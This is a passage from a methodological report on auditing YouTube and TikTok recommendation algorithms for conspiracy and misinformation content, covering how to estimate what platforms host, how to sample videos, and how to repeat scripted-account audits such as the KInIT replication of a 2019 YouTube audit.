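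Deterrence is also the harder part to measure, even for the platform. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives* explains that a company cannot easily assign creators at random to different versions of its algorithm, and that creators often take time to adapt. An audit that stops two months after an announcement will therefore miss much of any deterrence. One that continues for two years may capture it, but may also pick up the effects of other events in that period, such as an election or a pandemic.

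### Endogenous and exogenous change

Srba and colleagues sort these influences differently, into endogenous and exogenous changes. Endogenous changes come from the platform, such as a new algorithm or a decision to hide certain content. Exogenous changes come from outside it, such as new content, external events and the behaviour of creators. They take this distinction from *Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019), which collected Google results daily for every candidate for US federal office in the six months before the 2018 midterms.

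This distinction concerns where a change starts, whereas h and q measure where it takes effect. Removal is endogenous but changes h, and a loss of public interest is exogenous but changes q. Deterrence fits neither category well, since creators change their behaviour because of something the platform did. A fall in q is therefore not necessarily endogenous, nor a fall in h necessarily exogenous, although it is tempting to assume so when h and q are the only numbers available.

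Srba and colleagues suspected that changes in content caused most of the differences they found between 2019 and 2021. They also wrote that nobody could yet reliably tell changes within the algorithm from changes outside it, and wondered whether this was possible at all. Their suspicion is plausible, but it rests on examples such as the song, and they did not measure what the platform hosted. They reduced the problem within their own audit by spending an average of only five days on each topic. This gave the available videos and the algorithm little time to change during the audit, but it does not help in comparing 2019 with 2021.

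Researchers studying other platforms have had the same difficulty. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) notes that many factors besides a system's design influence how users behave at different times, which makes it hard to attribute causes or compare audits. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar et al., 2025) found that the results of earlier audits reproduced poorly and stayed valid only for a short time, and points out that the recommender and the content both change constantly.

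### Which videos belong in the pool

The value of h, and therefore of q, depends on which videos count as available to recommend. With a recommendation share of 9.5%, three invented but realistic pools give very different results:

| Pool | h | q |
|---|---|---|
| Every video on the platform | 1% | 10.4 |
| Recent videos about news and current affairs | 5% | 2 |
| Videos the recommender has shortlisted for a viewer | 15% | 0.6 |

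A critic could cite the first row to argue that the platform promotes harmful videos ten times as readily as others, and the company could cite the last to argue that it holds them back. Each claim would be true of its own pool, but these pools are poor baselines for this purpose. The first contains vast numbers of songs, lessons and family videos that no sensible recommender would place beside a news report, so a high q may only mean that conspiracy videos are more relevant there than cookery videos. The last is the shortlist, which outsiders cannot see. If YouTube excludes a video before ranking begins, the harmful share of the shortlist falls and q can stay the same, so a real demotion looks like a fall in supply.

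The choice of pool matters for a comparison over time because the odds of h often change by different proportions in different pools. If conspiracy channels halve their output, the harmful share of last week's uploads falls by about half at once, while the harmful share of YouTube's whole archive barely changes. A researcher who used the archive would find almost no change in supply and would wrongly credit demotion with the fall in recommendations. This could apply to the 2019 decline. Faddoul and colleagues collected recommendations beside each channel's newest video, and if YouTube mostly places recent videos there, the relevant pool turns over quickly. The end of a boom in uploads could then have lowered the harmful share much faster than deletions could.

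Another convenient pool is the set of videos that turned up at least once during the audit. This pool is seriously flawed because it leaves out any video the platform has completely stopped recommending. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 videos, 50 of them harmful, and stops recommending 25 of the harmful ones. The audit now finds 25 harmful videos among 975, so h appears to have fallen from 5% to 2.6%, although the platform still hosts all 50.

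Srba and colleagues found that videos appearing ten or more times made up about 17% of those they collected but 26% of those promoting misinformation, so frequent videos were 1.7 times as likely as the rest to promote it. This figure covers only videos that the accounts had already encountered, and each account had watched up to 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory, which was bound to affect what it saw afterwards. It therefore describes what those accounts saw repeatedly. It could be mistaken for a measure of relative promotion, but it doesn't show whether YouTube favours misinformation in general.

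Researchers also have to choose whether to count videos or views. A simple count gives a clip with 12 views the same weight as one with 12 million. Weighting by views corrects this, but many views come from recommendations. If a platform successfully demotes harmful videos, they collect fewer views and their weighted share of the pool falls, so the researcher again sees a drop in supply where there was none.

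The most defensible pool for testing a promise of demotion is probably all public videos of similar age, in the same language and on similar subjects, whether or not the audit encountered them. Matching by subject is important because removals can be concentrated in particular subjects. Of the 64 missing videos in the check by Srba and colleagues, roughly half were about vaccines and 15% were about the flat earth. A single figure for all misinformation would overstate the loss for some theories and understate it for others. Auditors should not match videos on views, likes or subscriber growth, since the policy itself may have changed them.

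### What each explanation would look like

Even without an exact value of h, the different causes should produce different patterns. Demotion should cause an abrupt drop in recommendations for particular channels while their videos stay online and the channels keep uploading. Recommendations for ten channels dropped suddenly in the Faddoul data, which is consistent with demotion. But deleting many videos at once would cause an equally abrupt drop, so it is essential to check that the videos are still online.

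If recommendations fell because the supply of videos shrank, uploads should fall at the same time, or more links should go dead, while the platform recommends each remaining video about as often as before. Deterrence would also reduce uploads, but only after recommendations fell. The order therefore helps distinguish the two explanations, though less so when a company phases in its policy over months and creators hear about it in advance.

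A loss of public interest should be more gradual than a demotion, and should affect videos on both sides of a subject. People who are bored with the moon landing will watch fewer videos that call it a hoax and fewer that debunk that claim. A well-aimed demotion would affect only the hoax videos. This comparison takes little extra work because many audits already label debunking videos separately, but it fails if the platform's classifier confuses the two kinds or if the company is promoting debunking videos at the same time.

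News events usually cause a spike that fades. *The news feed is not a black box*, a longitudinal study of how Facebook's algorithm treated news, found that unusual movements in engagement with sport clustered in July 2014, during the football World Cup, which is an obvious outside cause. Two thirds of the unusual movements in engagement with news occurred in 2016, especially around June, when Facebook gave more priority to posts from friends and family. That change is an obvious explanation for the news cluster, but the Brexit referendum also took place in June 2016, so the date alone does not establish the cause.

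The fall in recommendations of far-right and other political channels in February 2019 is easier to interpret. In the Queensland audit, the odds that a recommendation led to this network fell by a factor of about 21. Most of the network's videos stayed online for months. Even if nearly half had disappeared by the end of February, the reduced supply would explain a factor of about two, and relative promotion must have fallen by a factor of at least ten. Deletions could account for the rest only if the missing videos had previously attracted almost all of the network's recommendations.

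## Measuring how much harmful content a platform still hosts

To separate demotion from a change in supply, a researcher needs an estimate of h, the harmful share of the pool, for each period. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) call the lack of such figures a "denominator problem". For example, a search for prominent anti-vaccine campaigners on Facebook finds thousands of mentions with billions of views, but nobody can tell whether that is a lot without knowing how much else people post there. Platforms do not publish a list of everything they host, so outsiders have to estimate supply from the part they can reach.

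### Rechecking known videos

The simplest method is to keep a list of labelled videos and check regularly which are still online. The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a Slovak research centre, did this every week for three years with videos that it had labelled for a 2021 audit. KInIT's *Does YouTube fight misinformation videos?* gives the percentage that had disappeared by the end, and for two of the groups it separates the seed videos from those the audit came across later:

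| Videos | All | Seeds | Encountered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting misinformation | 21.1% | 32.2% | 10.3% |
| Debunking misinformation | 6.4% | 8% | 5% |
| Neutral | 6.3% | | |

The debunking and neutral videos show how many videos normally disappear because their owners delete them or make them private. Videos promoting misinformation disappeared more than three times as often, and the reasons suggest that YouTube was responsible for most of the difference. YouTube's actions accounted for 60.5% of the missing promoting videos (35% through account removals, 21.5% for breaking its guidelines and 4% for breaking its terms), or about 13% of all the promoting videos. The equivalent figure for all neutral videos, including copyright removals, was just over 1%. Losses without any explicit action by YouTube were much closer, at about 8% of promoting videos and 5% of neutral ones.

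Even so, YouTube may not have judged all of that 13% to be misinformation. When it removes an account, all of the account's videos disappear, and the one that broke the rules may not have been among those counted here.

The difference in loss rates between seeds and encountered videos matters more for anyone who wants to use the 21.1% elsewhere. For the two rates to average 21.1%, almost half of the promoting videos must have been seeds. If only a tenth had been seeds, the same two rates would have given an overall loss of about 12.5%. The 21.1% therefore describes this list of videos, not YouTube's misinformation in general, and is hard to compare with the 14% that Srba and colleagues found missing after one year.

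KInIT does not explain the gap. One likely reason is that researchers choose seeds that are clear examples of a well-known theory, which are also easy for YouTube to identify. The encountered videos had already got past YouTube's moderation, since YouTube was still showing them in 2021.

Ordinary losses also vary widely between samples. *A First Look at Scams on YouTube* (2021) rechecked its videos after five months and found that 30% of the scam videos and 11% of the others were gone. In *Chameleon Channels* (2025), 3.3% of 1.4 million channels disappeared within about three months. Because there is no standard rate of loss, a recheck needs a comparison group from the same collection, as KInIT had.

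The main weakness of this method is that it tracks only old videos. KInIT's list dates from 2021 and can only shrink. Suppose YouTube hosted 1,000 videos promoting a theory, 211 disappeared over three years, and uploaders posted 300 new ones. The recheck would show a 21% fall, even though the number on the platform had risen by 9%, to 1,089.

Videos that disappear quickly are missing from such a list too. *YouTube COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) cites an estimate that YouTube takes 41 days on average to remove a video that breaks its rules. Researchers who label videos several months after upload will miss many that YouTube removed. They can reduce this problem by labelling a batch of new uploads every month and following each batch separately. This would show whether removal was getting faster or slower, but not how many harmful videos people were uploading.

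### Searching by keyword

Researchers usually count new uploads by searching for them. YouTube's data interface (API) lets a program send a query and receive the details of up to 500 videos. Researchers can get around this limit by searching separately for videos published on each day. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, tested this method with eleven queries, including "Ukraine war", "obesity" and "Eurovision". They repeated the searches every week for six months, each time asking for everything published since 15 October 2023.

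The interface returned about 450 videos for each of the 20 days before the search, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for each earlier day, both for "Ukraine war" and for "mukbang" (videos of people eating large meals). The pattern moved forward with the search date. Most videos the researchers found in April 2024 no longer appeared in November, although most if not all of them were still on YouTube.

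Rieder and colleagues also searched five times for videos about the European Parliament election, always asking for those published between 9 May and 9 June 2024. They counted how many mentioned both Europe and an election in the title, description or tags:

| Date of search | Videos returned | Videos that match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 8,354 | 2,105 |
| 15 July | 3,035 | 1,246 |
| 19 August | 635 | 500 |
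| 23 September | 621 | 491 |
| 28 October | 610 | 485 |

The ten most viewed videos from the first search were all still on YouTube, but only five of them appeared in searches from August onwards. A researcher who used the number of search results to measure how many election videos YouTube hosted would conclude that three quarters had disappeared within ten weeks.

A single search that looks back over several months creates the opposite error, making a constant supply of videos appear to grow. If people upload the same number every day, the results will show about 20 a day at the start of the period and 450 a day at the end. Suppose a platform announced a demotion policy three months ago and the share of its recommendations going to these videos has not changed since. A researcher who saw the apparent twentyfold rise in supply would wrongly conclude that the policy had kept that share from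 rising too.

Using shares instead of counts does not solve this. In the election searches, 25% of the videos returned in June matched the keywords, compared with 79% in August, because the off-topic videos dropped out of the results faster. The share of relevant videos appeared to triple while YouTube's collection stayed almost the same. If the search also drops conspiracy videos faster or more slowly than others, the estimate of h will also shift without a matching change in what YouTube hosts. Nobody has measured whether it does, and none of the eleven queries was about a conspiracy theory.

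The best way to keep weekly counts comparable is to search at a constant delay, for instance every Monday for the previous week's uploads, so that each count has roughly the same gaps. To check whether a video has been deleted, researchers should look it up by its ID instead of searching again, since the interface still provides details of any public video.

But a constant delay does not make the results complete or stable. Rieder and colleagues found 2,407 mukbang videos from one week in May. When they repeated the search a week later, it returned only 775 of these, along with 1,510 others from the same days. In a small test, ten searches in a row for "chatgpt" found a total of 773 videos from a single day, compared with 456 from the first search alone.

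Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical queries for 12 weeks and also got highly inconsistent results. The interface seemed to select videos at random in a way that depended on how popular the topic was at the time. This is a particular problem for testing demotion, because if the public loses interest in a theory, a search may return fewer videos about it even though the supply is the same, leading the researcher to conclude wrongly that the supply has fallen.

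The search engine also belongs to the platform under test. Zheng and colleagues point out that a platform might return only videos it has vetted or that pass some level of popularity. If YouTube lowers a video in search as well as in recommendations, the video may drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026), which collected up to 50 videos for each of 19 search terms about debunked claims, warns against treating its results as estimates of all YouTube content on those topics.

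### Sampling video addresses at random

Random sampling avoids the bias of search rankings. The address of every YouTube video ends in an 11-character ID, so a researcher can try random IDs until enough of them lead to a video. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, used this method to describe YouTube as a whole.

There are quintillions of possible IDs and almost all are unused, so trying them one at a time would take far too long. But YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization in IDs, so one query can cover many of them. One of the researchers wrote in *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) that a couple of such shortcuts made the method about 32,000 times as efficient. Over several months the team collected more than 10,000 videos and watched and labelled about 1,000 of them. The group now uses a faster variant that takes a few hours.

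For a rare category, 1,000 videos is far too few. If p is the harmful share and e is the margin of error as a fraction of p, the sample needed for 95% confidence is roughly

n = (1.96 ÷ e)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

For a margin of 20% either way, e is 0.2. The table also gives the sample needed in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting that the share has halved, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

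| Harmful share | Expected in 1,000 videos | Sample for ±20% | Sample per period to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 1% | 10 | 9,500 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 96,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 960,000 | 470,000 |

If 0.1% of a platform's videos are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Finding none would be compatible with any share up to about 0.3%, which would be millions of videos on a platform with billions.

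Software can do most of the labelling, but when harmful videos are rare, most of its flags can be wrong. If 100 of 100,000 videos are harmful, a classifier that finds 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful videos and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags will be wrong. People can correct these errors by watching the 1,089 flagged videos instead of all 100,000, but they would still have to estimate separately how many harmful videos the classifier missed.

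A sample of the whole platform is also too broad for most audits, because about two thirds of YouTube videos have fewer than 150 views, as Zheng and colleagues report. Researchers can narrow the sample to recent videos in one language on one subject, but they must then draw many more random videos to find enough that qualify. If 2% of random videos are recent English-language news and 5% of those are harmful, detecting a halving of the harmful share takes 900 news videos per period, and therefore 45,000 random ones.

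*TubeCensus* (2026) notes that random sampling of IDs also cannot capture historical trends. A sample drawn today misses videos from 2018 that are no longer online, so it cannot measure what YouTube hosted before its January 2019 pledge. Even regular sampling from now on may be difficult, because YouTube has become quicker to slow down or block automated queries. Zheng and colleagues attribute this change partly to companies that collect videos to train AI models.

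Random sampling takes months on TikTok instead of hours, but the first half of each video's ID encodes the second at which the user posted it. Researchers can therefore sample uploads from a chosen date, which suits a before-and-after comparison as long as they do it soon enough to catch videos before deletion. Matsumoto, Coehlo and colleagues (2026) measured supply alongside views. They labelled more than 3,800 TikTok videos by hand, in representative samples covering a combined 37 weeks, and counted how many videos took each side on abortion and on Israel and Palestine, and how many views each side received.

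### Estimates from TikTok's research interface

TikTok also has an official interface for approved researchers. Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales (2024), in *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, used it to collect 1.5 million videos, each at least a minute long, that people in the United States posted from 2021 to 2023. They started with ten terms, such as "illuminati" and "reptilians", and looked for hashtags used in similar contexts. They watched five videos for each of the 197 candidates and kept 92 openly conspiratorial hashtags and 28 coded ones, such as #radiowaves, which people used for theories about weather control. Using these hashtags, they identified 1,363 conspiracy videos.

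To turn this into a count for the platform, the researchers estimated the total number of long videos from how often the same video turned up twice. If N is the number of different videos in the sample, N₁ the number that appear only once and K the number of draws including repeats, the estimated total is

M = N ÷ (1 − N₁ ÷ K)

Suppose 1,000 draws produce 900 videos that appear once and 50 that appear twice. Then N is 950, and M is 950 ÷ 0.1 = 9,500. More repeats would suggest a smaller pool.

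Conspiracy videos on TikTok peaked at 0.2% of long videos in the third quarter of 2021 and then settled at around 0.1%. The share fell even though the number of conspiracy videos grew, reaching about 1,000 a month in 2023, because the total number of long videos grew faster. If TikTok reported only that the share had halved, it would be telling the truth but leaving out the increase in conspiracy videos.

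Corso and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher. They checked their labels on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged videos and found strong agreement with their own judgement. But if 1% of the unflagged videos were conspiratorial, a sample of 100 would include only one on average, and the hashtags would have missed about 15,000 videos, more than ten times as many as they found. The trend is also uncertain, because the measured share would fall if creators stopped using obvious hashtags but kept posting the same claims.

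The restriction to long videos leaves out most of TikTok. In two random samples of about 10,000 videos each, videos of a minute or more made up only 0.4% before TikTok began paying creators for longer videos in May 2023, and 1% afterwards. The payments changed the mix of videos on the platform within weeks, although Corso and colleagues saw no particular effect on conspiracy videos.

The interface is another source of error. In an earlier test, *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), the same three researchers requested random videos from around the world and received at most 65% of the number they asked for. More than 55% of those they received dated from a Saturday, which they attributed to a malfunction. The formula for M assumes that every video is equally likely to turn up, so if the interface keeps returning videos from the same days, repeats become more common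 and the estimated total is too small. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, found that the interface supplied transcripts for only about 10% of content, and more often for American men, so researchers who label videos by what people say in them would need to make their own transcripts.

### How quickly supply can change

All these methods work best when the supply of harmful content changes slowly, and AI has made rapid changes much easier. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of 26 channels that mixed real news with invented events. One video falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. Most of the videos had synthetic narration, and five channels had AI-generated newsreaders.

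The channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, but the view count is a poor measure of how far the false stories spread. One channel accounted for over a billion of the views, and many videos were about real events. Some of the accounts were years old and may have changed hands or purpose in 2025, so their lifetime totals could include views of quite different videos. *Chameleon Channels* documents this kind of repurposing, which is a problem for any audit that relies on a fixed list of channels, because a listed channel can stay online while its owner or content changes.

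A keyword search with fixed terms would also fail to track this network. Several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched together to Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran. A researcher searching only for Ukraine would have seen a surge in content that came partly from the same producers changing topics.

Rechecking the same channels would not measure supply any better. On 23 March 2026, 23 of the 26 channels were still active, and while some channels became unavailable during the research, new ones with the same features appeared. Removal can be much faster. *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (DFRLab, 2025) reports that YouTube suspended most of the identified channels before the investigation ended. But the number of suspended channels is a poor measure of supply if producers can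 replace them in a few days.

Some of these removals have nothing to do with a misinformation policy. Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia* reported on channels that falsely claimed, for example, that large companies were closing their shops in California. When Semafor pointed out several of them to YouTube, the company removed them under its spam rules, which forbid using automation to produce large numbers of repetitive videos. The office of California's governor said that, through a programme against unauthorised use of people's faces, it had worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 other accounts, which YouTube then removed. Auditors would find less misinformation after these removals and could easily attribute the drop to a misinformation policy.

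Nobody has measured what share of YouTube's videos comes from such channels. Semafor cites an estimate by Kapwing, a video-editing company, that low-quality AI content makes up more than 20% of what YouTube shows new users. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found synthetic images in about 25% of top TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. Both figures cover what the platforms displayed, not what they hosted, and most of this content may not be misinformation. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, but many of these will never reach a public platform.

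Even a small network of channels could distort the results of an audit that covers a narrow pool of videos. Suppose uploaders post 10,000 news videos a week, 500 of them harmful, and the platform recommends each harmful video twice as often as each of the others. Harmful videos then make up 9.5% of recommendations. Now suppose 26 new channels each post ten videos a day, a fifth of them fabricated. This adds 1,820 videos a week, including 364 harmful ones, and raises the harmful share of uploads from 5% to 7.3%. If the platform also starts recommending each harmful video only about 1.33 times as often as each of the others, a cut of a third, harmful videos still make up 9.5% of recommendations. Auditors who did not measure supply would conclude that the platform had done nothing.

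## Repeating an audit with scripted accounts

Researchers can also test a platform's promise by repeating an earlier audit. If scripted accounts with the same habits are recommended fewer conspiracy videos the second time, something has changed, even if the cause is unclear. Such accounts also capture personalised recommendations, which are missing from the daily record of 2018 to 2020.

The most detailed example concerns YouTube. In mid-2019 Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra audited how it handled 9/11, chemtrails, the flat earth, the moon landing and vaccines. In March 2021 a team at KInIT repeated much of their audit, expecting to find less misinformation because YouTube had pledged to reduce it. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results, and Srba and colleagues extended the analysis a year later.

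### How a scripted account works

In the KInIT audit, a program operated the browser for each account, which followed one subject and went through four steps:

1. The program logged in to YouTube, saved the home page and ran five searches, such as "9/11 conspiracy". This recorded what YouTube offered before the account had watched anything.
2. It played 40 popular videos promoting the conspiracy theory, in random order and for up to 30 minutes each. After each video it saved the first 20 recommendations beside it and then the home page. After every second video it repeated the five searches.
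3. It did the same with 40 videos debunking the theory.
4. It deleted the account's history so that the account could be used again.

The team tried to make the accounts differ only in what they watched. All connected from Northern Virginia and had the same date of birth and no stated gender. The 2019 audit had used more than 150 accounts because it also tested the effects of age, gender and location. Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, report that none of these three factors significantly affected the search results of new accounts, although they sometimes mattered once an account had a history.

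The program also waited 20 minutes after each search, because earlier studies had found that one search can influence the next for about 11 minutes. These pauses added up to about 67 hours per run, which is partly why each subject took five days.

In a trial, only about 70% of recommended videos were the same across repeated runs with identical settings, so the team ran ten accounts for each subject. The 50 runs recorded almost 400,000 recommendations, search results and home page items, covering 17,405 different videos. Five people labelled 2,914 of these videos by hand. They labelled all the search results, but only the recommendations beside the first two videos of the run and the last two of each phase.

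### Scoring recommendations and search results

Both audits gave a video +1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked or mocked it, and 0 if it was neutral or about something else. The recommendation score is the average of these labels, which is the same as

score = share of promoting videos − share of debunking videos

A score of +1 means that every video promotes misinformation, and −1 means that every video debunks it. The score does not show what share of the recommended videos promote misinformation, because a list with 10% promoting and 20% debunking videos scores −0.1, and so does a list with 40% promoting and 50% debunking.

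For search results, the audits used a ranked score that gives more weight to videos near the top. If there are n results and x is the label of the video at rank r, then

ranked score = sum of x × (n − r + 1) ÷ (n × (n + 1) ÷ 2)

With ten results, the first has a weight of 10, the last has a weight of 1, and the divisor is 55. If the first video promotes a theory, the last debunks it and the other eight are neutral, the ranked score is (10 − 1) ÷ 55 = 0.16. The ordinary average would be 0.

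### What changed between 2019 and 2021

After the accounts had watched videos promoting misinformation, the average score of the first six recommendations was −0.07 in 2019 and −0.04 in 2021. The ranked search score went from −0.46 to −0.42. Both scores moved slightly towards misinformation, but neither change was statistically significant.

The recommendation scores for individual subjects varied much more:

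| Subject | 2019 | 2021 | Main change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | Promoting videos rose from 18% to 27% | No |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | More neutral videos | No |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | Very little | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Debunking videos rose from 23% to 40% | Yes, better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | Promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%, and debunking videos fell from 29% to 9% | Yes, worse |

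The overall result is close to zero mainly because the changes for vaccines and the moon landing almost cancel out. Without vaccines, the average of the other four subjects improves from about −0.01 to −0.05. The direction of the overall change therefore depends on which subjects are included.

About three quarters of the worsening in the vaccine score came from the loss of debunking videos, and the rest came from a rise in videos promoting misinformation, from 1% to 8%. Only that rise counts against YouTube's promise, which was to recommend less misinformation, not more debunking. Similarly, the moon-landing scores imply that videos promoting misinformation fell from about 15% to 8%, which is better evidence of improvement than the increase in debunking videos.

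The 2019 result for vaccines was unusually good. YouTube recommended more debunking videos to accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos than to accounts that had watched neutral or debunking ones. Juneja and Mitra attributed this to YouTube's efforts to recommend fewer anti-vaccine videos. By 2021 the pattern had largely disappeared. In the "Up Next" position, the share of debunking videos fell from 77% to 19%, while neutral videos rose from 22% to 70% and promoting ones from 1% to 11%.

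### A pandemic, a song and a busy channel

COVID-19 probably explains many of the additional neutral videos about vaccines. Neutral videos also increased in search, from 12% to 35% of results, while debunking videos fell from 85% to 61%, which leaves promoting videos at about 3% before and 4% after. Yet the ranked score worsened from −0.80 to −0.63, the only significant change for any subject in search. The score gets worse when an accurate news report about a COVID-19 vaccine replaces a debunking video, even though the report contains no misinformation.

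The Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title could move the score in either direction. It counts as 0, so the score improves if the song replaces a video promoting the theory and worsens if it replaces one debunking it. In two chemtrails searches, the share of promoting videos fell from 45% to 12%. Some of that drop could have come from people uploading and watching a popular song, but Tomlein and colleagues do not say how many of the search results were the song.

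Results for two of the flat earth searches became much worse, while others improved. One of the two was "flat earth british", which probably got worse because channels with similar names had posted new videos. A single conspiracy channel had also become more active. With five searches per subject and ten results per search, one channel can easily affect the average. If its videos replace five neutral ones in a single search, the subject's unranked score rises by 0.1.

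### How comparable the two audits are

Some of the 2019 seed videos had disappeared by 2021. The KInIT team reused the rest and found more through YouTube, other search engines and known misinformation websites. If the missing videos were the most blatant ones, the new accounts may have watched milder material and received milder recommendations, which would make YouTube look better in 2021.

The longer viewing history probably had the opposite effect. The 2019 figures come from recommendations beside the last ten of 20 videos watched, and the 2021 figures from those beside the last two of 40. In the team's trials, the recommendations sometimes changed noticeably after 20 videos but sometimes only after 30 or more. The longer history could account for the entire increase in promoting videos about 9/11. During the 2021 audit, these videos' share of the first ten recommendations rose from 14%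 at the start to 43% after the accounts had watched 40 promoting videos.

Srba and colleagues trained a classifier to label the recommendations that nobody had labelled by hand, including those in the middle of each run. They could have reduced this problem by using those labels, but they compared the last two videos with the last ten from 2019. The classifier would have introduced its own errors, since only 68% of the videos it labelled as promoting misinformation really did, and it found only 65% of the videos that did.

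The video playing at the time also strongly influences the recommendations. When the accounts switched to debunking videos, the share of debunking recommendations jumped after the first one. The results from the end of a phase therefore depend partly on which two videos came last. Playing the videos in random order and using ten accounts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Different people labelled the two sets of recommendations. When the KInIT team relabelled the 2019 seed videos, its members agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.82) more than with the original labels (0.69). Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The agreement was reasonably good, but a small difference in judgement could still change the average score by 0.03. It would have been a better check to have one team label a mixed sample of recommendations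 from both years without knowing the dates.

The most serious problem is that the first audit came too late to serve as a "before" measurement. Juneja (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, confirms that it took place in the middle of 2019, after YouTube had promised to act against vaccine misinformation. It also followed the January pledge on borderline content. In early June, YouTube was already reporting that US viewing of such content from recommendations had fallen by more than half, and the raw frequency in the daily record had reached its low of 3%. If YouTube made most of its improvement in the first half of 2019, a comparison between mid-2019 and 2021 would miss it.

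Audits on only two dates also cannot establish a trend. Conspiratorial recommendations in the daily record rose and fell considerably within months, so comparing two of those months could have shown an improvement, a deterioration or no change, depending on which two were chosen.

### What "no improvement" means

The KInIT team found no significant overall improvement "despite recent pledges by YouTube". This describes the test fairly, but it means only that accounts scripted to watch dozens of conspiracy videos had about the same average score in March 2021 as similar accounts in mid-2019.

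The true score could have improved somewhat or worsened by more than the measured 0.03. The 2021 average comes from two videos in each of 50 runs, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.31. If these 100 observations were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 0.06 in either direction. It is probably wider, because accounts following the same subject watched the same videos.

The result also cannot show whether YouTube demoted misinformation, because the team did not measure how much of it the site hosted in either year. A surge in anti-vaccine uploads during the pandemic could have raised these videos' share of recommendations from 1% to 8% even if YouTube was demoting them more strongly.

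The audit's accounts also represent an extreme kind of user, and even they were mostly recommended videos that did not promote misinformation. Across the labelled points in each run, 7% of the first ten recommendations promoted misinformation and 19% debunked it. Srba and colleagues acknowledge that videos promoting misinformation were relatively rare for most topics. The audit did not cover newer theories such as QAnon.

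The replication is still useful evidence against a broad claim of progress. If YouTube had greatly reduced misinformation for such users between the two dates, the audit should have found improvements across most subjects, but it found a significant improvement in recommendations for only one.

### Repeating audits on TikTok

Mosnar et al. had much more trouble repeating two audits of TikTok's "For You" feed in early 2025. The work took about nine person-months over five months. The original audits examined which user actions influence recommendations. They didn't examine misinformation, but scripted audits of misinformation depend on the same actions.

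Some of the problems came from the earlier research. The published code for one audit was missing essential parts, and the code for the other was no longer available. The papers also left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. In some cases the original design was counterproductive, because accounts spent less time watching videos that matched their supposed interests than watching other videos.

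TikTok changed its web pages several times during the study, so the researchers had to rewrite their program. It also banned five accounts before the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts so quickly in Italy that the researchers could not run the audit there. One possible reason was that some of the internet connections they had rented were not in the countries advertised.

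TikTok may not have registered everything the scripted accounts did, which was the hardest problem to notice. The researchers requested the accounts' records under European data protection law. The viewing histories matched what the accounts had watched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while those made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

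This makes the main finding hard to interpret. The earlier audits found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, while Mosnar et al. found that watching a video did. TikTok may have changed its recommender, or it may have ignored follows made on the website. Requesting an account's records is therefore an important check, because a program can click a button without affecting the recommendations.

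The feeds of identical accounts had also become less alike. Their average similarity was 35% in the earlier audit and about 10% in 2025, when the researchers measured it from the videos' hashtags. With this much variation, comparing one account from each year could show a large difference even if nothing had changed. The choice of measure matters too. Feeds in different countries looked very different when the researchers counted the proportion of shared hashtags, but much more similar when one matching hashtag was enough.

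In a newer audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) made the accounts behave more like people. They used a language model to decide whether each video matched an account's interests and opinions. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the others. In one part of the study, 32 accounts first watched 25 videos about the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics, then used the feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. They also watched and liked any cooking videos they came across, which gave the researchers a neutral subject for comparison.

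Each subject had eight accounts, half on each side of the argument. Together, the accounts received these numbers of videos about their own subject:

| Subject | Videos received |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos about vaccines on either side. Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds for every subject except politics. Pecher and colleagues see this as a sign that TikTok suppresses some subjects. They point out that hashtags about vaccines and US politics were similarly popular, so popularity alone cannot explain the difference.

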